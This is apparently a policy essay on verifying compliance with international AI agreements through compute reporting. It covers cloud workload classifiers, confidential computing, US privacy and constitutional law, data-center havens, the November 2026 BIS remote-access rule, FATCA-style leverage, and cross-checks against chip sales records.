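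| Classifier and jobs examined | Reportable jobs flagged | Other jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% errors each way, all 10,000 jobs | 19 | 499 |
| Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, all 10,000 jobs | 20 | 305 |
| 5% errors each way, only the 60 largest jobs | 19 | 2 |

The second row assumes that the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured would apply to whole jobs at a provider. In their data, over 97% of the flags were correct, but 867 of their 1,404 runs were training, so only 537 could be flagged by mistake. They also classified 30-second stretches, whereas a provider can watch a large job for months. Longer observation averages out random errors, but it doesn't help if an unusual scientific program looks like training from beginning to end.

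The third row shows a much better remedy. If billing data show that only 60 jobs used enough chip-hours to reach the threshold, the provider can ignore the other 9,940. Assuming that all 20 reportable runs are among the 60, the same mediocre classifier now gives two false alarms. The improvement comes entirely from data that every provider already has, but it relies on adding up usage across accounts with a common owner.

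With only 60 jobs left, the provider could simply ask all 60 customers what they are doing and use the classifier to test their answers. Heim and colleagues suggest a process of this kind:

1. The provider lists the hardware setups it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently.
2. It collects readings from known workloads on each setup, ideally together with other providers that use similar hardware.
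3. It sets technical thresholds or trains a classifier on those readings.
4. It checks the identity of every customer that wants such a setup and asks what the customer intends to run.
5. It compares the readings with the declaration and investigates where they disagree or the classifier is unsure.

Someone also has to decide how suspicious a reading must be to be flagged. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator would accept more false alarms to miss fewer training runs, while a provider would rather not flag honest customers. The authority should therefore set the threshold, or at least approve it.

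When an authority monitors individual chips, false alarms multiply with the number of chips. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if that rate held, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour. An authority would do better to monitor a random sample of chips and respond only when many of them trigger alarms at the same time, as they would during a large training run.

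Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks don't face this problem because they don't have to infer what an account is for.

### Confidential computing

Cloud providers usually encrypt customers' data in storage and in transit. But chips ordinarily have to work on decrypted data, which are exposed in the machine's memory during processing. Confidential computing protects the data at this stage by processing them in an isolated area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, that even the firm operating the machine can't read. Nvidia's H100 and data-center processors from AMD and Intel have this feature.

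*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes how the three largest cloud companies all sell computing that keeps customers' data hidden from the provider. Amazon's staff can maintain its protected machines only through a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Microsoft can't read a customer's unencrypted data when the customer turns the protection on. Google advertises its version for AI work in particular.

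Confidential computing hides a customer's code and data from the provider, but the provider still knows who the customer is, which machines they rent and for how long, and can still measure the electricity those machines use. The hardware's design determines which of the chip's counters the provider can still read, so a scheme that relied on chip readings could lose them as more customers turned the protection on.

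The same hardware could help an authority by letting a customer prove a chosen fact about its work without revealing anything else. In outline, this would work as follows:

1. The customer and the authority agree on a program that measures the fact, such as the number of operations in a training run.
2. The customer runs this program alongside its own code inside the protected area.
3. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built into the chip.
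4. The authority checks the signature and the fingerprint, which show that the agreed program ran unaltered, and receives only the result.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could show in this way that it had run a particular safety test or had not used a certain dataset in a training run. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and researchers had done less work on auditing training than on auditing finished models. One method for verifying training data still required the customer to share sensitive data with the verifier.

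A proof also covers only the machines that produced it. A customer could prove that it ran only inference on one cluster, but not that it trained no model elsewhere. In an international agreement, the other states would have to trust the company that put the keys into the chips, and for many large clusters that company would be American.

### Legal limits on access and disclosure

Contracts are the easiest obstacle to remove. Lu reports that Amazon promises not to access or use customers' content without their consent, and to disclose it only when the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and answers government requests only if they come through valid legal process. Google's terms are less explicit and let it process customer data to provide, secure and monitor its services. SIIA warned that providers would have to renegotiate existing contracts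 to collect the information in the 2024 proposal. Renegotiating to collect information on training practices and security records would be disruptive. For billing data and cluster readings, Heim and colleagues think providers would mainly need to explain in their terms of service how they use the data, with little change to current policies.

The US Stored Communications Act is a more serious obstacle. It forbids providers to give the government records about their customers unless an exception applies, and the legal process it requires depends on the type of information. BSA described these levels:

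| Type of information | Examples in a compute report | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic subscriber information | Name, address, means of payment | Certain types of subpoena |
| Other records that aren't content | Probably chip-hours and the dates of a training run | Court order |
| Content | Code and training data | Warrant |

Each of these procedures begins with a request about a particular customer. A report modeled on the Common Reporting Standard would be sent automatically, without a request, so it fits none of the three. SIIA added that an executive order or an agency's rule can't override a statute. If the trade bodies read the Act correctly, Congress would have to create an exception before American providers could file such reports.

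The Act does allow disclosure with the customer's consent, so a voluntary scheme might work if providers asked for consent before renting out a large cluster. If a regulation forced every large customer to consent, a court might question whether the consent was real. The Act also lets providers give non-content records to anyone other than a government body, so they could give them to a private auditor. A court might object to that too if the auditor's only job was to pass the records to the government. A short amendment to the Act would be safer than either route.

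SIIA raised a narrower objection, arguing that continuously logging customers' IP addresses would amount to a "pen register", which records whom a person communicates with and requires a court order. A scheme for large training runs can leave out IP addresses, because they reveal almost nothing about what a customer's chips are computing.

Congress can't override constitutional limits by amending a statute. Lu analyzed compute monitoring under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable government searches, and the First, which protects freedom of speech. Lu concluded that a government could probably require usage reports but not access to encrypted content.

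The Fourth Amendment binds private companies only when they act as the government's agents. In 2020 a federal appeals court found that Google was not an agent when it detected images of child sexual abuse in a customer's files. The law required Google to report such images if it found them, but not to search for them. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would similarly not have made cloud providers agents, because it required them to report only training they knew about. A law that required them to search customers' data might make them agents.

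Customers also have weaker protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a telephone user can't expect the numbers he dials to stay private, but it distinguished the numbers from the contents of the call. Lu compares the amount of compute a customer buys and the customer's usage logs to the dialed numbers. Encrypted code and data resemble the contents of the call, and the customer has visibly tried to keep them private by encrypting them. Courts have not decided whether this protects encrypted data in the cloud.

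Cluster and chip readings fall between the two, and more detailed readings are closer to content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from a chip revealed a neural network's design and even its parameters. A customer could reasonably object to a probe that takes ten million readings a second but would have little reason to object to a daily average of power use. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court treated thermal imaging of a house as a search, although its reasoning relied heavily on the special status of the home.

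The First Amendment also limits what the government can make companies say. A 1985 decision, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, lets the government require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if this isn't unduly burdensome. Lu expects that a duty to report that a customer ran a training job of a certain size would pass this test. A duty to report the provider's judgment that a model could help with cyberattacks might not, because that judgment involves an opinion. Requiring a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would probably count as compelled speech, since courts have treated code as speech.

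The argument about encryption is the least certain part of this analysis. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that performs a function, and commentators disagree about how to classify encryption software. The best-known dispute, over the FBI's demand in 2016 that Apple write software to bypass an iPhone's security, ended without a ruling because the FBI got into the phone by other means. But a reporting scheme doesn't depend on this argument, because it can work without decrypting anything.

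These limits come from American law, and other parties to an agreement would have their own. SIIA warned that the 2024 proposal might go beyond what foreign data-protection rules allow. Each party would need to check its own law and, if necessary, pass an exception for the same list of fields.

### A field for use

A report on compute can still include a field for use if the customer fills it in. Each large customer would state whether it used a cluster mainly to train models, to run them or for something else, and whether any of the inference produced training data. The provider would add, from its own data, the cluster's average power use and how much it varied, the volume of traffic with the internet, and whether the customer used confidential computing. Daily figures would be enough and would reveal little about the model.

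The provider would not have to say whether it believed the customer. Its part of the report would stay factual, which is legally safer for the provider, and an authority that can compare many customers and ask further questions would make the judgment.

For clusters above the reporting threshold, the authority should assume training unless the customer shows otherwise. If it assumed inference, a customer could avoid scrutiny by describing its use vaguely, and the authority would have to prove what happened on machines it can't see into. A company that serves millions of users can usually support its claim with traffic records. A customer whose 20,000 chips ran at full power for three months and sent almost nothing to the internet would need other evidence that it wasn't training a model.

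## Finding an authority to receive reports from a haven

France learns about its depositor in Mauritius only because Mauritius has a reporting law and a tax authority that applies it. A haven for data centers has no such law or authority for compute. It attracts operators by not applying AI rules that other states have agreed on, so those states would have to get the report some other way.

### One data center, five states

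Suppose a French developer rents 100,000 Nvidia H100s for a month in a haven. At 40% utilization, that is enough for a training run of about 10^26 operations. A company incorporated in Switzerland operates the data center, and its parent company is Japanese. Nvidia designed the chips in the United States.

| State | Legal hold | Means of enforcement | Office that could take the report now |
|---|---|---|---|
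| Haven (data center) | The building, the machines and the people who work there | Inspectors, police, permits, the power supply | None |
| Switzerland (operator) | The company, including what it does abroad | Fines, action against directors | None for compute |
| Japan (parent) | The parent, which can order the operator to hand over records | Fines on a company with more to lose | None for compute |
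| United States (chips) | Export, resale and some later uses of the chips | Refusing licenses and future chips | BIS, for export licenses |
| France (customer) | The developer, and the models it offers in the EU | Fines, loss of the EU market | European Commission, for large models |

The haven has by far the best claim to receive the reports, since only its officials can enter the data center. The other four states can give orders to companies but have no physical access to the machines. The Common Reporting Standard depends on this kind of territorial control.

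The haven could also forbid operators to disclose customer data, so an operator that received one of those orders would have to break one state's law or the other's. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) warned of such a conflict over a different American rule, on affiliates of blacklisted companies. EU privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data that the rule required.

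Switzerland's claim is weak because incorporation is easy to move. The operator could transfer its lease to a new company in the haven within weeks. A parent company with shareholders, lenders and a stock-market listing can't leave Japan so quickly, so Japan is a better place to send the report.

Tax law already has a report that works this way. Multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million file a "country-by-country" return with the tax authority of the parent company's home state. The return lists revenue, profit, tax and staff for every country where the group operates. Tax authorities exchange these returns with each other. If the home state doesn't take part, another state where the group does business can demand the return from a local subsidiary.

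For havens, this is a better model than the Common Reporting Standard because the report doesn't have to start in the haven. The Japanese parent would list every data center in its group, with each one's capacity and largest customers, and Japan would forward the French customer's entry to France. The method fails if the parent is also based in the haven and the group has no business elsewhere.

France can also require the developer to declare all the compute it uses, at home or abroad, just as it taxes residents on their worldwide income. But while a report on a hidden bank account brings France tax revenue, a report that a French developer has exceeded an agreed limit would oblige France to act against one of its own leading companies, perhaps while rivals elsewhere carry on. France should therefore get a copy of the report but not be its only recipient.

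An agreement could settle in advance which state collects the report. The host state would do so if it is a party, otherwise the parent company's state would, and failing that the operator's. In each case, the customer's state would receive a copy and collect the developer's declaration. If neither the host nor any company in the group is within reach, the parties would have to rely on the customer and the chips.

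### The offices that exist in late 2026

No government appears to receive routine reports from cloud providers on how much compute each customer uses. Several offices receive related information, but mostly from sources other than cloud providers.

| Authority | Who reports to it | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, United States | Chip exporters and license applicants | License applications, and reports on some chip shipments to five countries |
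| Office of Emergency Services, California | Developers of frontier models | Serious safety incidents |
| European Commission | Developers | Notice of models trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| EU database on data centers | Operators with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment | Energy and water use |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Security assessments and filings on algorithms |
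| Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, Malaysia | Anyone exporting or transshipping American AI chips, under a rule of July 2025 | Notice 30 days in advance |

The European Commission comes closest to what an agreement would need, because it receives an actual training total and can fine a developer that withholds it. But the figure comes from the developer alone. If the French developer left out the month it spent training in the haven, the Commission would have no report from a provider to check the total against.

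BIS can act against companies outside its territory, but it mainly learns where chips are going, not what customers do with them. The Chinese filings concern services offered to the public and the content of those services, so they would not cover a model that a company trained but did not release. Malaysia's notices cover chips that leave or pass through the country, whereas a report on compute use would concern the chips that stay.

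The Malaysian case is still encouraging because a major host state has given an existing ministry a new duty to watch AI chips. A state could have its export-control office or telecommunications regulator receive compute reports instead of creating a new AI agency, provided the law lets that office demand the reports and pass them to other parties. Tax authorities had collected bank data for their own purposes long before the Common Reporting Standard, but most states would have to develop a similar practice for compute.

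### The US rule of November 2026

The newest American rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), relies on US control over the chips. It took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as a presidential order requires, which affects searches of its text.

The rule closes part of the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they couldn't buy. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites reports that Chinese companies might access 670,000 H100-equivalents remotely. That would raise China's access to advanced compute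 by about 60% in 2026.

BIS did not declare cloud rental an export. It put the duty on the chips instead, and it now depends on whom the data center serves:

1. Before the chips move, a supplier needs a license if it knows they will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (the capacity of about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another state under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there count too. The location of the data center makes no difference.
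2. If a data center starts serving such customers above the threshold after its chips have arrived, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer needs the license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a firm that took no part in the original sale.
3. Data centers that were already providing this much compute have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

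BIS will judge applications case by case. It expects data centers and exporters to investigate their customers, including whether people in the embargoed states directly or indirectly own or control them. Putting the chips inside a foreign product doesn't remove the duty, because the rule applies to any share of American content.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social networks, because it doesn't consider them the same threat. Applying this exemption requires knowing what the chips are being used for. An operator that can't see its customer's software may have to take the customer's word for this, and the customer could later switch the same chips to training.

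The other main part of the rule requires suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt on condition of reporting. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), and the firm supplying the chips files them, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also restores earlier license requirements for several other groups of countries and tightens checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for foreign designers.

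BIS skipped the round of public comment that usually comes before a rule takes effect (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026).

The headquarters test is simpler than tracing beneficial owners, and it extends to foreign subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring (2026) report that BIS had already clarified in May that supplying chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary requires a license even if the subsidiary operates outside China. But people can disagree about which country a company belongs to. In articles published on the same day, Stan called Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, a Singapore company, while Johnson called it Chinese.

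### What BIS would learn about the five-state case

The new duty on data centers doesn't apply to a French customer, because France is not under an arms embargo. The developer could complete its run of 10^26 operations without anyone having to tell BIS about the rental. BIS might know that the chips went to the haven if that shipment needed a license, but not who used them or for how long.

If the customer were Chinese, the data center would need a license, and BIS would learn of the arrangement from the application, which would describe planned rather than actual use. A license can require later reports, but the general rule doesn't require anything like a bank's annual return, which has the same fields for every customer above a threshold.

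BIS also has no duty to share the information with anyone, so Japan, Switzerland and France would hear nothing unless the US government chose to tell them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the rule, keeps license applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. The rule governs licensing and doesn't provide for governments to exchange reports.

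The rule is also more lenient in one respect than an agreement could be. If an American developer rented the same 100,000 chips in the haven, its nationality would not trigger a license requirement for the data center. The United States wrote the rule to limit what companies from rival states can do, which it can achieve without collecting information on its own companies.

Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face consequences similar to those in a treaty. BIS lists import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status under US export controls. It could also blacklist the foreign companies involved or temporarily cut them off from American exports. A haven loses little by ignoring a foreign request for information, but losing its supply of chips would end the business that made it a haven.

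### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS reached data centers by attaching conditions to chips because its power over cloud services is uncertain. Morrison Foerster also describes some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable. Congress could settle the uncertainty about BIS's power with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

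Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's version, *S. 3519* (2025), on December 17, 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee. The two texts differ a good deal.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access BIS could control | Any foreign person's | That of governments, companies and people tied to China, Hong Kong, Macau, Iran, North Korea or Russia |
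| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction, if the Secretary finds that its use could pose a serious risk | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Services | Any network connection, including the cloud | Infrastructure as a service |

IAPS thinks the Senate text is too narrow and recommends adding platform services, because a customer barred from renting bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform. The House text seems to go further and cover finished software sold over the internet, which might also give BIS power over access to AI models. Commerce has already used other powers to control such access, when it told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals.

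The House text is more useful for a reporting scheme. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate a French developer's rental in the haven if the Secretary found a serious enough risk. The 2018 Act already allows BIS to require advance notice of an export instead of a license, and the bill appears to extend that option to remote access. BIS could then ask for notice of every large rental of American chips without requiring licenses for most of them. Under the Senate text, it could ask only about customers from the listed places.

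Neither version would impose a duty on anyone until BIS wrote the regulations. The House bill also has no provision for sharing notices with other governments.

Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported at the end of July that the Senate had not yet voted on the measure, and that Congress might attach it to the annual defense bill. An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024. If this one doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

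### How the United States made foreign banks report

The United States once had the same problem with American taxpayers who kept money abroad. It addressed this with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to identify their American account holders and report them every year. If a bank refuses, anyone who pays it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30% and send that to the US tax authority.

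Many banks could not have complied on their own because their countries' secrecy or privacy laws forbade it. Their governments had to choose between changing those laws and letting the banks pay. More than 100 governments made agreements with the United States. In the most common type, the bank reports to its own country's tax authority, which passes the data to the American one. The OECD built the Common Reporting Standard on this type of agreement.

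FATCA extracted information from havens and also gave them a reason to create the authority they lacked, which other states could then use. A similar approach seems the most promising for compute. A state with enough leverage would tell a haven that its data centers will lose something they need unless the haven collects reports from them and forwards those reports.

Withholding tax has several advantages over chip controls because it applies to every payment, in proportion to the bank's American business, and ends when the bank complies. If the United States refused all further chips after the first violation, the haven could still use those it had for years, until they wore out or became obsolete. In the five-state case, the 100,000 H100s could complete about 12 runs of 10^26 operations a year.

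The supplier state would therefore have to use its leverage before delivery. It could release the chips in installments, each conditional on the previous quarter's reports. A first installment of 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months for a run of that size, long enough for an authority to notice that the reports have stopped. Withholding spare parts and software updates might add pressure, but would probably not stop a determined operator.

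FATCA also shows how a reporting agreement can be unfair. The United States receives more detail from its partners than it sends back, and it has stayed out of the Common Reporting Standard. Its partners accepted this because their banks needed access to American markets. States that joined an AI agreement on the same terms would report to the country whose companies use the most compute but learn little about those companies.

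Some foreign banks responded to FATCA by closing their American customers' accounts. A data center could likewise turn away every customer from a listed country to avoid the paperwork. BIS may welcome that, but it would weaken a reporting scheme, because the rejected customers would go on computing elsewhere, possibly on machines that nobody reports.

### Making chip supply depend on reports

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to offering access to chips in exchange for oversight. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg said the rule aimed to give companies and destinations access to large clusters if they accepted certain safety and security conditions. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the rule also updated an existing authorization for trusted data centers.

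A narrower reporting requirement remains in export license conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that eased limits on chip sales to China, requires the final recipient to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks and keep out unauthorized remote users. Applicants must also give BIS a list of remote users from certain countries.

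BIS could add one more license condition, requiring any buyer of chips for a large data center to report its biggest customers each quarter. The haven would not have to pass a law, because the license would impose the duty. For the reports to be useful to an agreement, the license would also have to name the other governments that may see them, and customers would have to consent to this disclosure in their rental contracts.

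Chip companies would object that they would lose business. Industry and American partners and allies protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. They had a stronger complaint against that rule, which capped how many chips most countries could buy, than they would against a reporting condition, because a data center that reports can still buy as many as it likes. Confidentiality would still be a problem. A French developer may not want an American agency to know when its next model is training, particularly if American competitors have friends in Washington. Sending the reports first to the parent's state, and giving BIS only confirmation that they arrived, would reduce this worry.

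Dependence on a single supplier state is harder to fix. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months before the next administration abandoned it. BIS then loosened its policy on chips for China in January 2026 and tightened its rules on remote access in November. An agreement that relied on American licenses could become unenforceable after any election, and no one could use those licenses to enforce it against the United States.

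Other states also control production steps that Nvidia needs. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips in Taiwan, with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands all promised to supply only buyers that report, no single government could drop the condition unnoticed, and the other two would have some leverage over American companies. Getting them to agree would be slow, and Taiwan depends too heavily on American protection to threaten Washington lightly. Still, an agreement meant to last should not rely on one country's executive branch to keep the condition in place.

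The third difficulty is that havens may buy chips elsewhere. Johnson notes that China is working to build its own AI chip industry. American export law can apply to foreign chips made with American technology, but it covers fewer Chinese chips as Chinese suppliers learn to do without that technology. A strict condition on American chips could even help those suppliers by sending them customers who don't want to report.

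How much this matters depends on how many competitive chips China can spare for export, and on whether it joins the agreement. If China joined, it could impose the same condition on its own exports, and a haven would have no large supplier left. If it didn't, chip controls would work as long as American chips remained clearly better or more plentiful. I'd use that time to get host states to set up reporting authorities, since an office with its own law and staff may outlast the American advantage in chips.

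### Data centers under another state's law

A host state can also agree to let foreign law govern a data center on its territory. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps backups of important government data in Luxembourg in case an attack disables its systems at home. The site has protections like those of an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission. However, it is far too small to matter for AI training.

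Saudi Arabia has considered the same idea on a commercial scale. In April 2025 its communications regulator asked for comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law with three types of hub. In the first, a foreign government would have a data center for its own exclusive use. In the second, an approved operator would run a data center under a foreign state's law. In the third, a provider would host foreign customers' data in Saudi Arabia, and the law of a designated foreign state would apply to that data. A draft can change before enactment, so a drafter should check the current text.

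Such an arrangement could help with reporting. If a haven let Japanese law govern the Japanese group's data center, Japan would gain the right to demand records on site, and perhaps to send inspectors. The haven could keep the jobs and the electricity sales without writing any AI rules.

But hosting a data center under another state's law also offers a way out for states that refuse to join an AI agreement. If Saudi Arabia joined and hosted a data center under the law of a state that had not, Saudi officials could say they had no right to demand reports, and the foreign state would have no duty to supply them. The data center would then work like a haven inside a participating state.

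Bank reporting avoids this outcome because the duty to report doesn't depend on which commercial law applies. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone in the United Arab Emirates, has its own courts and commercial law. Financial institutions there still report under the Common Reporting Standard, and the Emirates' government exchanges the data.

An AI agreement could copy this separation. The host state would stay responsible for reports from every data center on its territory unless it had formally transferred that duty to another party to the agreement. It would have to publish a list of the sites where it had done so, with the capacity of each. Where several foreign laws applied inside one building, as they might under the Saudi draft, the operator would still report the site's total capacity to the host, so that no customer's chips went unreported because of a gap between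 legal systems.

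## Checking a report against a second record

A report is worth collecting only if the authority can tell whether it is true. For the French depositor, the second record is her tax return. If the bank in Mauritius reports €1,000 of interest and her return shows none, French officials can ask her why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a joint account whose other holder declared the money. But the comparison is simple, because both records give an amount of money for a period and her taxpayer number connects them.

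An authority could compare a report on compute with four kinds of record.

| Second record | What a mismatch could show | What it would miss | Does it exist in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's notice to a regulator | Compute from a source that didn't report, or large jobs the developer hasn't explained | Training that the developer passes off as inference | In the EU, for models above 10^25 operations |
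| Other providers' reports on the same customer | A large total split among several providers | Whether the total was one training run | Apparently not as routine reports |
| Chip sales and transfers | Chips that nobody has declared | What the declared chips did | In company files and export licenses, but apparently not as an international registry |
| Electricity data and site inspections | More machines than the operator declared | What the machines computed | Energy reports in the EU, but apparently no international inspections |

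### The developer's notice

The nearest thing to a tax return for compute is the notice that developers send the European Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The notice leaves out tests, failed experiments and inference, so an honest developer's cloud providers should report more compute than the developer does. By contrast, interest that a bank reports but a taxpayer leaves off the return is a sign of evasion.

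A shortfall in the providers' reports is more revealing. Suppose a developer declares 5 × 10^25 operations for a model, but all the chips its providers reported could have performed at most 2 × 10^25. Even with the 30% margin of error the Commission allows, the developer must have used its own machines or a provider that didn't report.

Discovering that a developer has declared too little compute takes more work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check the entries, and shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to complete a prohibited training run.

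An authority could apply the same method to a customer. Suppose providers report that one developer used 60 million H100 hours, and the developer attributes 20 million to a declared model and 32 million to serving users. The other 8 million hours could produce at most 5.7 × 10^25 operations, even at full speed with 8-bit numbers, which is too few for a separate run of 10^26 operations. If 25 million hours were unexplained, the authority could not rule out such a run.

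The check is weakest for the 32 million hours declared as inference, because the developer may have used some of them for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could rerun a sample of the declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets, a requirement they call "a tall order".

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to stop an operator from inventing its register after the fact. Equipment on the data center's link to the outside world takes a digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out and records the time. If the verifier later asks, the operator has to show that its declared jobs match the recorded traffic.

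The EU's notice comes with much weaker checks. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies had growing incentives to obscure what they report about themselves, and that the planned AI Act lacked robust spot checks. The EU has since begun enforcement. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, and set up a whistleblower tool. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, if the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that it was not notified about, it may also designate the model as one. A provider's report could alert it to such a model.

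The United States nearly had a second source of this kind. The failed September 2024 proposal would have required quarterly reports from both developers and cluster owners, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

### Adding up four providers' reports

Suppose four cloud providers each report that the same customer performed 3 × 10^25 operations in a year. Each figure is below 10^26, but the total is 1.2 × 10^26.

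The authority can add up a developer's use across providers only if it receives their reports. If a developer splits a run among four providers, with 3 × 10^25 operations at each, each share takes about 21 million H100 hours at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers. A reporting point of 23 million hours would catch a run of 10^26 operations at a single provider, but none of these four shares would reach it. The reporting point therefore has to be well below the amount the agreement limits. If it were 2.3 million hours, or about $7 million of computing at $3 an hour, a developer would need at least ten providers to avoid being reported. The authority would also receive reports on many customers that never come near 10^26, but these reports need only a few fields.

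The four reports also need a common customer number, since the customer may have signed through different subsidiaries. Each report should give separate identifiers for the company that signed and its ultimate parent. The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators already use for companies, could serve as both.

Resellers create the opposite problem, because the same chip-hours appear twice if a reseller reports a customer and the cloud provider reports the reseller. The reseller's report should name its supplier so that the authority can subtract the duplicates.

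The reports must also cover the same period. If one provider reports by calendar year and another by a financial year ending in June, the authority can't simply add their totals. Even if both use the calendar year, a run from October to March would be split between two reports, with perhaps 6 × 10^25 operations in each. Quarterly reports would let the authority add up any four consecutive quarters.

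Finally, the authority needs rates as well as totals, meaning how many chips the customer held and when. Each of these rental patterns gives roughly the same total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations:

| H100s rented | Most chips at once | What the customer may have done |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from each provider, all from January to March | 40,000 | One training run across four sites, or four separate runs |
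| 10,000 from one provider after another, for three months each | 10,000 | One run that moved from site to site, or four models in turn |
| 2,400 from each provider, all year | 9,600 | A service for users, many small jobs, or one slow run |

The total does not prove in any of these cases that the customer used all the compute for one training run. The customer could have trained four models with 3 × 10^25 operations each, or spent most of the compute on inference and failed experiments. The total is also uncertain, because each provider had to assume a utilization rate. If actual utilization was between 20% and 60%, the customer performed between 6 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

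Using four providers doesn't rule out a single run either. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers work as one, so several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. In the first pattern, heavy traffic between the sites would be a sign of a single run, and providers already meter the data that leaves a cluster. In the second, the developer would only have to copy the unfinished model three times, which would be much harder to notice.

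The authority should therefore treat the total as a reason to ask the customer for a breakdown by model. The customer's home state can do this only if the other states forward their providers' reports. An agreement also needs a second recipient, in case the home state prefers not to look, and that recipient should get the same four reports.

### Chip sales and transfers

Adding up reports can't reveal a provider that never filed one. Sales records can, because they come from the chip maker.

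Suppose a chip maker has sold 100,000 H100s to a cloud provider. The provider's reports account for 70,000 it rents to customers and 10,000 it uses itself. The other 20,000 may be idle, broken or resold, or may serve a customer the provider has left out. Those 20,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five months, so the authority has good reason to ask about them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would similarly use chip makers' sales records to check that mandatory reports are complete.

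Such a comparison stays accurate only if someone also records every later transfer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only five include reports on how much compute customers use. Koopmanschap and Barten think an authority could track new chips because production depends on so few companies: TSMC, ASML and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. They assess technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may well be harder.

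If every new chip entered the registry, the authority would have to search for unregistered chips only once, at the start of the agreement, but that search would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in a general category for China, and nearly 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of all the chips to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government that could demand sales records would do better.

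Still, the gap is large compared with what a violation requires. If those 3.4 million chips were as fast as H100s on average, 1% of them could complete about four runs of 10^26 operations a year. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield wrote in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that developers can't acquire or use tens of thousands of advanced chips without being noticed. That is probably true of a well-known company that buys them in one order, but the newer figures make it doubtful for a buyer that gets them through many small owners.

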